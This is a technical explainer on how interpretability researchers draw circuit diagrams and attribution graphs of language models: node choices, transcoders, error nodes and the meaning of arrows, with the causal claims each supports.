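# How circuit diagrams and attribution graphs are drawn, and what causal claims they support

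## What circuit diagrams and attribution graphs show

Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs show the computation inside a neural network. Boxes stand for parts of the computation, and arrows stand for the influence of one part on another. The whole drawing amounts to a claim that these parts, connected in this way, cause a particular behaviour. Such drawings come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by examining its internals. Most recent ones describe large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next.

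Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but its algorithm comes from training, which sets billions of numerical weights. Anyone with access can inspect these weights, but they have no labels. A circuit figure is a hypothesis about what some of them do. How far to believe it depends on how its author made it and, less obviously, on which object it depicts.

### Inside a transformer

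Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. As an example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin".

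At each token position a vector runs through the model from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the layer's attention part has made its addition. It follows, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it. Box-and-arrow drawings are feasible largely for this reason, since a researcher can take a sum apart and ask what each term contributed.

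Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that key's position. These weights form the head's attention pattern, and the mechanism that computes them is called the QK circuit. The head's "value" and output matrices, called the OV circuit, determine what it copies. At the last word of the Dallas prompt, for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and copy information about Texas from there. Standard attribution graphs show what a head copies, but not why it attends to the position it copies from.

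Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

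Using neurons as the boxes in a circuit diagram is a problem because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one arrow between them covers 25 possible connections. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

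Researchers commonly address this by training an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity as a much larger set of units, called features, with only a few active at once. They then read the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

### Ablation, patching and steering

An experimenter has to change something inside the model and run it again to show that the model used a "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt, because the feature can activate without being used.

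Ablation removes part of the model. Suppose one attention head appears to carry the state's identity to the end of the Dallas prompt. The experimenter sets the head's output to zero, reruns the prompt and checks whether the probability of "Austin" has fallen.

Patching replaces a value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run. For example, the experimenter runs the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", records the residual stream at the city's position, and pastes it into the Dallas run at the same layer and position. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the residual stream there carried the information that identifies the state.

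Steering turns features up or down by a chosen factor. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, gave Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". Without steering, the model continued in Spanish about basketball. When they set its Spanish-language features to −2 times their normal value, it continued in English. Their caption calls this ablation, though that term usually means setting features to zero. Papers in this literature use such terms loosely, so it is safer to check the factor used.

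### Two kinds of figure

One kind of figure describes how a model performs a task. The researcher collects many prompts that exercise a single ability, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and looks for a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to reproduce it. Barez and colleagues call this capability circuit discovery. The circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on the dataset, so the claim is about the original model's average behavior over those prompts. Each box in the diagram is a whole head or layer, and a single head can have unrelated functions on other text that the diagram will not show.

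The other kind, the attribution graph, explains one output on one prompt. Its nodes are features at particular token positions, input tokens, candidate outputs and leftover terms described below. Its arrows represent direct linear effects between nodes. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such a graph to an execution trace, the log of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model worked out 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

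The features in this finer-grained graph do not exist as separate parts of the original model, so the graph has to describe a substitute model that contains them.

### How the substitute works

The substitute starts from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input x as the MLP and tries to produce the same output y, by way of a wide middle layer of features:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.

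Here f sets weak or negative values to zero, each entry of z is one feature's activation, and ŷ is the imitation of y. Training pushes down the squared error between ŷ and y while also keeping the number of active features low. (A sparse autoencoder, the better-known relative, reconstructs the same activity it reads. A transcoder goes from the MLP's input to its output, and so steps over the nonlinear part that makes neurons hard to trace through.)

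*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder approximates each MLP's output by summing what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%.

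The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by its imitation. When it runs on its own, it drifts from the original because each layer's error feeds into the next. On a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. But Barez and colleagues worry that a result on a small model with familiar text is weak evidence about large models or unusual inputs.

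For a graph, the researcher needs something closer, and builds a local replacement model for the one prompt under study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every attention pattern, every normalisation factor (the number by which the model rescales the stream before each component reads it) and every MLP output.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
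4. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants become the graph's error nodes.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph's arrows are based on these contributions.

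The local model can match the original's output exactly and still compute it differently, because constants make up any difference between them. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, so the constant is 2. If the input is halved and the transcoder outputs 4, the local model returns 4 + 2 = 6, while the real MLP might return 3 or 9. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give an exact match on the original input, since the constants would supply the MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether the two models respond alike when perturbed, which only experiments can establish.

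### Four objects behind one picture

A published figure might seem to describe any of four things: the original model, the local replacement model, the pruned graph or the summary figure. Each step from one to the next leaves something out.

The largest loss in replacing the original model is the explanation of how attention patterns form. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model supplies "Sally" using a head that attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". With attention patterns fixed, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model more likely to output "Sally", not why the head attended to it. The graph also can't explain whatever the transcoder failed to learn, which appears as error nodes that have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The remaining features may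 compute the output differently from the original model.

The graph includes only those features of the replacement model that are active on the prompt. A feature that matters because it was suppressed therefore has no node unless the researcher adds one by hand. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes the weaker nodes and arrows. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and, by Ameisen and colleagues' own measure, reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

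A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, too many to print. To make the summary figure, researchers choose the features that seem to matter, group similar ones into labelled boxes and draw a few arrows. They measure this step less than any other. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate how much of the behaviour their printed subgraphs account for, because the subgraphs often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

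Researchers usually test the graph by intervening in the original model, then print the results on the summary figure as percentages beside the boxes. The figure then combines arrows that describe the substitute model with percentages that describe the original. A percentage can support only the arrow that its experiment tested, but readers who don't know that the arrows and percentages come from different models will tend to treat it as support for every arrow.

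### What "circuit" has come to mean

"Circuit" once had a more definite meaning. Olah and colleagues used it in 2020 for a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. They could look up the weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one, see that the strong positive weights formed a curve, and rebuild the detector by setting the weights by hand. Each edge was a fixed part of the network and had the same value for every image.

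Language models made that harder to keep up, since attention changes the connections between positions with every prompt. Researchers turned to whole heads and MLP layers, and counted a part as belonging to the circuit if interfering with it changed performance on a task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models choose words ahead of time, uses this later sense and describes a circuit as a set of units, ideally minimal, that are causally relevant to a behaviour and explain it. Feature circuits applied the idea to finer units, scored by estimated effect. Barez and colleagues define a circuit more broadly still, as any subgraph of the computation, with components or features as nodes and information flow as edges.

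A reader now learns little from the claim "we found a circuit" without knowing how the edges were scored, because the scores may depend on the prompt, the auxiliary network and the attribution method. Ameisen and colleagues also computed feature-to-feature weights that hold for every prompt, which is about as close as their method comes to a circuit in the 2020 sense. But they found that a large weight can join two features that are never active together on ordinary text, in which case the weight has no effect on that text.

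The tools people use in 2026 are divided in the same way. Auto-Circuit and EAP-IG are for circuits of heads and layers, while general libraries such as TransformerLens and NNSight give access to a model's internal values. For attribution graphs, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs interventions. It needs ready-made transcoders, which PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library, for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs. People can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

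Attribution graphs have begun to include nodes for attention, whose absence is the largest gap in the standard method. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now draw graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a replacement model that covers attention as well as the MLPs. Attention features appear in these graphs as triangles, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that led it to attend from one position to another.

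## Deciding what counts as a node

Anyone drawing a circuit has to choose the nodes before drawing the edges. The nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, transcoder features or, in recent work, small pieces of the weight matrices. These options divide the model in different ways, not just at different levels of detail, so a computation that fits in one node under one scheme may take up four under another, or have no node at all.

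### Attention heads and MLP blocks

Heads and MLP blocks are part of the model's architecture, so researchers can ablate them in the original model without training an auxiliary network to find them or arguing about whether they exist. A researcher who draws one as a box is claiming that the model relies on it for the task. Readers tend to infer more than this and assume that the whole component works on the task.

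Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, tested how much of a component a task uses. They put an adjustable mask on every block, head and neuron at once. A mask set to 1 keeps the unit's normal activity, and a mask set to 0 replaces it with the unit's activity on an altered prompt, such as one in which a war began in 1901 instead of 1950. They then trained the masks so that as many as possible were set to 0 while the model's predictions stayed close to the original ones. Many neurons inside components that coarser methods had marked as important were irrelevant. Tasks also differed in how many whole blocks they needed. Working out who receives the gift in a sentence with two names required every MLP block, although the best-known diagram of that circuit leaves the MLPs out. Most MLP blocks could be removed when the task was to choose an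 end year later than the start year.

A node for a single head can also leave out part of a mechanism that spans several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token. A figure would conventionally label it the "previous token head". But when they split up the attention weights, they found a single pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, that produces this behaviour in several heads of the layer. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately.

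### Neurons

Neurons are also original parts of the model, but much smaller. Researchers usually object to drawing them because many respond to several unrelated things, which leaves the box without a good label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they measured in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the activations between the MLP's two matrices. The nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which probably makes them more natural units than the output's coordinates. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs.

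Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do", and the score is the gap between the logits of the two verb forms. The researchers ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the gap, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at that size. This result also depends on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, an older way of estimating effects, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. Neurons matched features only under RelP, a newer method that runs one backward pass through a linearised copy of the model.

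They then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups much like the ones Lindsey and colleagues had drawn for Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. One neuron in layer 23 had a surprisingly large effect on its own. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

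This is good evidence that people can read a circuit made of neurons, but weaker evidence that the drawn circuit includes most of what is there. The 23 neurons are under a tenth of those traced, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some labels are imprecise: the "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The old objection therefore still applies in a milder form, because the neurons are numerous and some are hard to label accurately.

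Whether neurons are better nodes than transcoder features is still an open question. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder they tried performed much better than neurons. But their neuron baseline set every activation below a threshold to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test the same tracing algorithm with ordinary neurons swapped in. Arora and colleagues' own benchmark compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders. Neurons do have the clear advantage of needing no reconstruction step. The nodes are the model's own activations, so the graph needs no error nodes for what a dictionary missed.

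### Pieces of the weights

Features and neurons are both units of activity. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights instead. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call parameter subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Subcomponent c reads from its input along the direction V_c and writes along the direction U_c. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, from 0 to 1, at every token position. If the value is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent at that position, together with any mixture of other unimportant ones, should not affect the output. The team split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 were used in the end, and an average of 205 were important at each position.

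Drawing such a box means claiming that a particular part of the original weights was needed at a particular token. This is closer to the original model than a transcoder feature can be, because any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. A transcoder is a wider network that may use different nonlinear units, so it can represent computations that the original could not. Attention also has its own boxes, with separate ones for queries, keys, values and outputs. When the team allowed more subcomponents, the number in use stayed flat, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

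Readers need to know what "active" means in such a graph, because it can reasonably refer either to a subcomponent's causal importance or to how strongly the incoming vector aligns with V_c, regardless of what happens afterwards. For example, one query subcomponent responds strongly to forms of "to be", but it mostly becomes important when the attention layer can attend to an earlier word such as "it" or "there". Under the second definition, a figure would include many boxes that had no effect on the output.

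The method has only been shown on a small model. Running that model with only the subcomponents that have nonzero importance raises its validation loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some subcomponents also have mixed meanings so, like neurons, they can be hard to label. One that helps predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown" responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, perhaps particularly scientific ones.

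In the same example, the choice of unit changes the number of steps in the drawing. The path that carries femaleness from "princess" to the prediction of "her" passes through four boxes: two for the matrices of the first MLP, one for the values in the last attention layer and one for that layer's output. In a transcoder graph, a single feature could cover both MLP boxes, and the attention layer would be part of an arrow. Four boxes would become one even though the model did the same thing, so step counts can be compared only between graphs that use the same kind of node.

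### One box for the whole prompt, or one per token

Any of these units can have one box for the entire prompt or a separate box at each token position where it is active. Diagrams of attention heads usually use one box per head, while attribution graphs use a separate box for each position. Ameisen and colleagues define a feature node as a feature at a particular position, and neuron graphs follow the same rule.

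Some findings are lost if a diagram's nodes don't specify token positions. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before it. When the researchers suppressed these features and turned up features for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. A single box labelled "rabbit" would show that the model represented the word, but not that it did so before starting the second line.

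Drawing a separate box for each token position makes graphs large. With the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a ten-token prompt produces about 2,350 feature nodes before pruning. Separate boxes also make it hard to average over prompts, because the seventh token may be a city in one sentence and a verb in the next. Researchers who want one circuit for a whole task therefore either write prompts to a fixed template or merge the positions. Ablating a merged box removes the component at every position at once, so an effect shows only that the component mattered somewhere in the prompt.

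Even when a box has a token position, the position shows only where the unit is active, and the unit's causes and effects may lie far from that token. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each one most strongly and traced the activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. As for effects, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time. So a unit drawn above "Dallas" may depend on much earlier words, and the text right around "Dallas" may be a poor guide to what the unit does.

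### How the dictionary changes the chain

Anyone who draws a transcoder feature as a node is claiming that the feature was active at that token in the substitute model and that its label describes what it responds to. The number of these nodes between input and output depends heavily on whether the transcoder is cross-layer or per-layer. A per-layer transcoder has a separate dictionary for each MLP, and the features in each dictionary contribute only to that MLP's output.

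Ameisen and colleagues measure this with average path length. They take the absolute strengths of the arrows into each node and scale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. If s_ℓ is the total strength of all paths with ℓ arrows from the input tokens to the output, the average is

(Σ ℓ · s_ℓ) / (Σ s_ℓ).

For example, if paths of two arrows carried 60% of the strength and paths of three arrows carried the other 40%, the average path length would be 2.4. On a prompt that asks for a capital-city analogy, the average was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Both dictionaries had 10 million features, and the model, prompt and answer were the same.

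For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this whole chain into features in layer 1.

On the favourable reading, the long chain was mostly repetition. The model keeps "Copenhagen" available from layer to layer, perhaps strengthening it on the way, and each per-layer dictionary has to learn the concept again. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the cross-layer transcoder as a way to draw once what would otherwise appear as several nodes for the same computation. Using a single cross-layer feature also avoids the break that occurs when one per-layer dictionary lacks its Copenhagen feature, which would stop the analyst from tracing the chain any further back.

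But some of the Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph did more than repeat each other. They activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has it, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here, because it reaches the right answer by a different route.

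The way these transcoders are trained gives a reason to expect such shortcuts. For example, a model might check in its first layer whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then check in its second layer whether both are true. Four binary inputs give only 16 cases, so cross-layer features in the first layer can recognise the relevant cases directly and write the correct result to both layers. The transcoder then needs no features in the second layer, and its graph would show two one-step computations side by side where the model has one computation with two steps.

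The training penalty makes this cheap. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for feature i is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i),

where a_i is the feature's activation, c is a constant and W_i is all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. Suppose each output vector has length 1. A feature that writes to four layers then has ‖W_i‖ = √4 = 2. Where tanh is roughly linear, that feature costs about half as much as four equally active features that write to one layer each. Training therefore rewards reaching over several layers, whether or not the model had an intermediate step there.

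*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this failure in a toy Boolean model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The evidence for real language models is preliminary. The two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The per-layer graph also describes a substitute for the model, and the model may well use fewer than the seven steps it shows.

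A short chain in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes few steps. Anyone whose claim depends on the number or order of steps should trace the prompt with both kinds of dictionary. If the resulting graphs differ on a middle step, the next test is to suppress that step in the original model.

The vertical position of a cross-layer feature's box can mislead in a smaller way, because it shows only the layer where the feature reads. Each outgoing arrow adds up everything the feature writes before the target. The box looks the same whether the feature writes mainly to one or a few layers or keeps writing through the last layer.

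### Error nodes

An error node represents whatever the transcoder's features failed to reproduce, not a mistake by the model. This remainder can contain any number of concepts, so nobody can label the node, and every path traced back to it ends there.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on such nodes. The graph completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens. The replacement score is stricter, measuring the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report almost the same completeness for cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

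Chain length probably explains much of that gap. If error nodes supply about a fifth of the input at every step, 64% (0.8²) of the influence remains after two steps back. If they supply 22%, 37% (0.78⁴) remains after four. These rough figures are close to the reported scores. A high replacement score is therefore not independent evidence for cross-layer features, because a graph with fewer steps loses less influence to error nodes. A transcoder that skips a real step also shortens the chain, which raises the score.

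More recent dictionaries still leave much unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored several transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the best reached a completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62. On average, more than a third of the influence on the output therefore began in error nodes, even though the graphs scored 90% on completeness, the more lenient measure.

Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had set off the refusal. The transcoder had learned from more ordinary text. This is a problem for safety work, where people often most want to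 understand strange inputs. If a figure of this case left out the error nodes, it would show refusal features with no visible cause, and a reader might conclude that the model refuses by default.

### Features that are absent because something suppressed them

Unlike error nodes, suppressed features don't appear on the graph, even though their inactivity sometimes explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The default graph for that question can show how the model gets to basketball, but not why it answered instead of declining.

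Ameisen and colleagues found these features by running pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an invented name, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. An analyst can use this comparison to choose which inactive features to add to the graph. But there are tens of millions of inactive features, so the analyst must already suspect that suppression is involved and think of a suitable second prompt. Much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they otherwise don't require a hypothesis in advance.

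Some scoring rules can pick up silent units without this extra step, provided there is a comparison prompt. For their grammar test, Arora and colleagues scored a neuron v as

[v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v,

where x is the prompt, x′ is its altered partner and m is the quantity to explain. When they had no partner prompt, they used v(x) · ∂m/∂v. Suppose a "can't answer" neuron has the value 0 for Jordan and 5 for Batkin. The second formula always gives it a score of zero, so it could never get a box. The first gives −5 · ∂m/∂v, which may be large. Whether a silent unit appears in the figure can therefore depend on what the researcher compared the prompt with.

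The completeness and replacement scores don't show whether a suppressed feature is missing, because they are based only on nodes already in the graph. A graph could score 0.95 on both and still omit the suppressed feature that determined the answer.

### What to state about the units

A figure should identify its units precisely enough for someone else to find the same boxes. "Neurons" is too vague if it could mean either MLP activations or MLP outputs. If the units are features, the figure should include the type and size of the dictionary and, for a cross-layer transcoder, a note that one box can write to many layers. It should also show whether boxes are specific to a token position, what made a unit count as active, and whether attention has its own boxes or is included in the arrows. If the graph has error nodes, the figure should include their share of the influence and any tokens where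 they dominate. Every graph should also have a note on whether anyone looked for suppressed features and, if so, which comparison prompt they used.

A short description can cover all this. For the neuron version of the Dallas circuit, it might read: "Boxes are groups of MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, traced separately at each token. We chose 23 neurons by hand from 257 above the attribution threshold, after excluding 12 others. No boxes represent attention. We did not search for suppressed neurons."

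## Deciding what an arrow stands for

In published figures, an arrow from A to B can stand for at least five quantities: a weight in the network, a read from or write to the residual stream, the effect of patching one path, the damage from removing an edge, or a linear attribution. Each supports a different claim about the model, but readers tend to take any arrow to mean that A causes B. The choice of quantity can also determine whether an arrow is drawn at all.

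### Weights, reads and writes

A weight is the simplest thing an arrow can stand for. Two neurons in consecutive layers of a plain network have a single number between them. Two features in a language model usually have several layers between them, but both use the residual stream: the source adds a vector to it, and the target later takes the dot product of its own encoder vector with whatever the stream contains. Multiplying the two vectors gives a "virtual weight". For a cross-layer feature, which may write several times before the target reads, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

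V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · e_t,

where d_s^ℓ is the vector that source s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and the sum covers every layer at which s writes before t reads. The arrow then means that one more unit of the source's activation adds V_st to the target's input through the residual stream. No prompt appears in the formula, so this holds on every prompt, apart from the rescaling that normalisation applies. It doesn't follow that the source is ever active at a moment when the target could use it.

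Arrows for reads and writes show how a model's parts are connected. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known example, a diagram of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The diagram has a residual stream for each important token, with attention heads between the streams. Arrows show which streams each head reads from and writes to. They don't show magnitude, and a reader can conclude only that a head moves information from one position to another.

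The diagram separates two kinds of influence that later figures often merge. One head can affect a later head's values, which changes what the later head copies, or its queries and keys, which changes where it attends. In this circuit, some heads write into the queries of later heads and so reduce their attention to the repeated name. An attribution graph would have no arrow for that influence, as explained below.

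### Patched paths and removed edges

Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which puts a number on an arrow by experiment. To find out whether a head h directly affects some later set of components R, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on an altered sentence, with three unrelated names in place of the original ones, and record h's output.
2. Run the original sentence, but send R the recorded output from h. Use only the direct routes, which pass through residual connections and MLPs and through no other attention head.
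3. Recompute everything after R as usual, and measure the change in the gap between the logits of the two names.

The experimenter repeats this over many pairs of sentences and takes the average. The arrow from h to R then stands for the average change in the gap when h sends R what it would have sent for other names. Both sentences in a pair have the same grammar, so the test can't detect grammatical information that h sends in both cases. The test's main advantage is that it runs in the original model, with all the nonlinear parts working.

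Removing an edge asks how much of the behaviour disappears without it. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, a study of a neural network that models motion vision in the fruit fly, scores connection j as

e_j = (M_clean − M_without j) / M_clean,

where M measures the behaviour. If M is a logit gap that falls from 4 to 3, the score is 0.25. The sentence is then: "With everything else in place, the model loses a quarter of the gap when we remove this connection." That is still incomplete until the author adds what replaced the connection's signal, which could be zero, an average or the signal from another input.

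A second path can hide the effect of cutting an edge with everything else in place. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a model with two identical, separate paths, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Cutting one does no damage because the other still works, so testing them one at a time would score both at zero. A procedure that looks for the smallest working circuit would keep one and discard the other. A missing arrow therefore means that the model can produce the answer without that edge, though it may still use the edge every time.

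Testing edges in pairs would catch this case, but the fly network has 604 types of connection, which already make 182,106 pairs. The strongest single edges also don't necessarily form a working circuit. When Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest measured effects and zeroed the rest, he needed to keep a median of 320 to reproduce the network's behaviour on most of the test clips.

### The edge in an attribution graph

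Computing an attribution edge involves no removal or patching. It is a way of dividing up a sum.

Before the threshold, a target feature's input is h_t = e_t · x, where x is the residual stream at the target's layer and position. Because the stream is a sum, and the local replacement model holds attention and normalisation constant, each earlier contribution reaches x through a fixed linear map. A source with activation a_s therefore contributes

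A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

and h_t is the sum of these contributions over all earlier nodes. The factor w_{s→t} collects every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ Σ_p (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ π_p e_t.

Here p is a path and π_p is the product of its steps. At each layer the path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head. A head multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and by the attention weight it gave to that position on this prompt. A path can go through several heads in succession, but never through another transcoder feature, because those features have their own nodes.

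Take a source with activation 2 and a target at the same token. The residual path between them has strength 0.5. There is also one head that would contribute 0.5 if it attended only to this token, and since it puts half its attention there, the attention path has strength 0.25. The edge is

2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5.

On another prompt, the source again has activation 2, but the head attends to a different position. The attention path now contributes zero, so the edge falls to 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, even though the model's weights and the source's activation are the same. If the two features had been at different tokens, the edge would have disappeared, because only attention moves information between positions and there would have been no residual path.

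So the arrow means that, on this prompt, in the local replacement model, the source supplied 1.5 units of the target's input. The effect of removing the source depends on the rest of the target's input and on its threshold. If the target receives 3 units in total and needs 2 to activate, it would switch off without the source. If it receives 10, it would stay on at a somewhat lower level. The arrow would be equally thick in both cases in a figure that scales thickness by A.

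The researcher runs one backward pass from each target to get all of its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. The arithmetic is exact. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) made this point about an earlier version of the method, in which transcoders and frozen attention form a strictly linear graph for a given input, so tracing it doesn't require approximating a nonlinear function. This exactness applies only to the substitute model, not to the original.

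*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* still used the formula in August 2026, with attention held constant. Neuron graphs need a different calculation because they have no transcoder to bypass the nonlinear parts. Arora and colleagues treat each nonlinear function as a constant multiplier, fixed at the scaling it applied on that one input, and halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Without the halving, each factor would get credit for the whole product, so the credits for 3 × 4 would add up to 24 instead of 12. Edges in both kinds of graph are called attributions, but their values aren't comparable between the two.

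### Sign, and direct against total effect

A positive attribution edge raises the target's input, and a negative one lowers it. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. A negative edge into an active feature means that the source lowered the feature's input but other inputs outweighed it. A drawing should show the sign, for instance with colour, because the influence scores used for pruning discard it.

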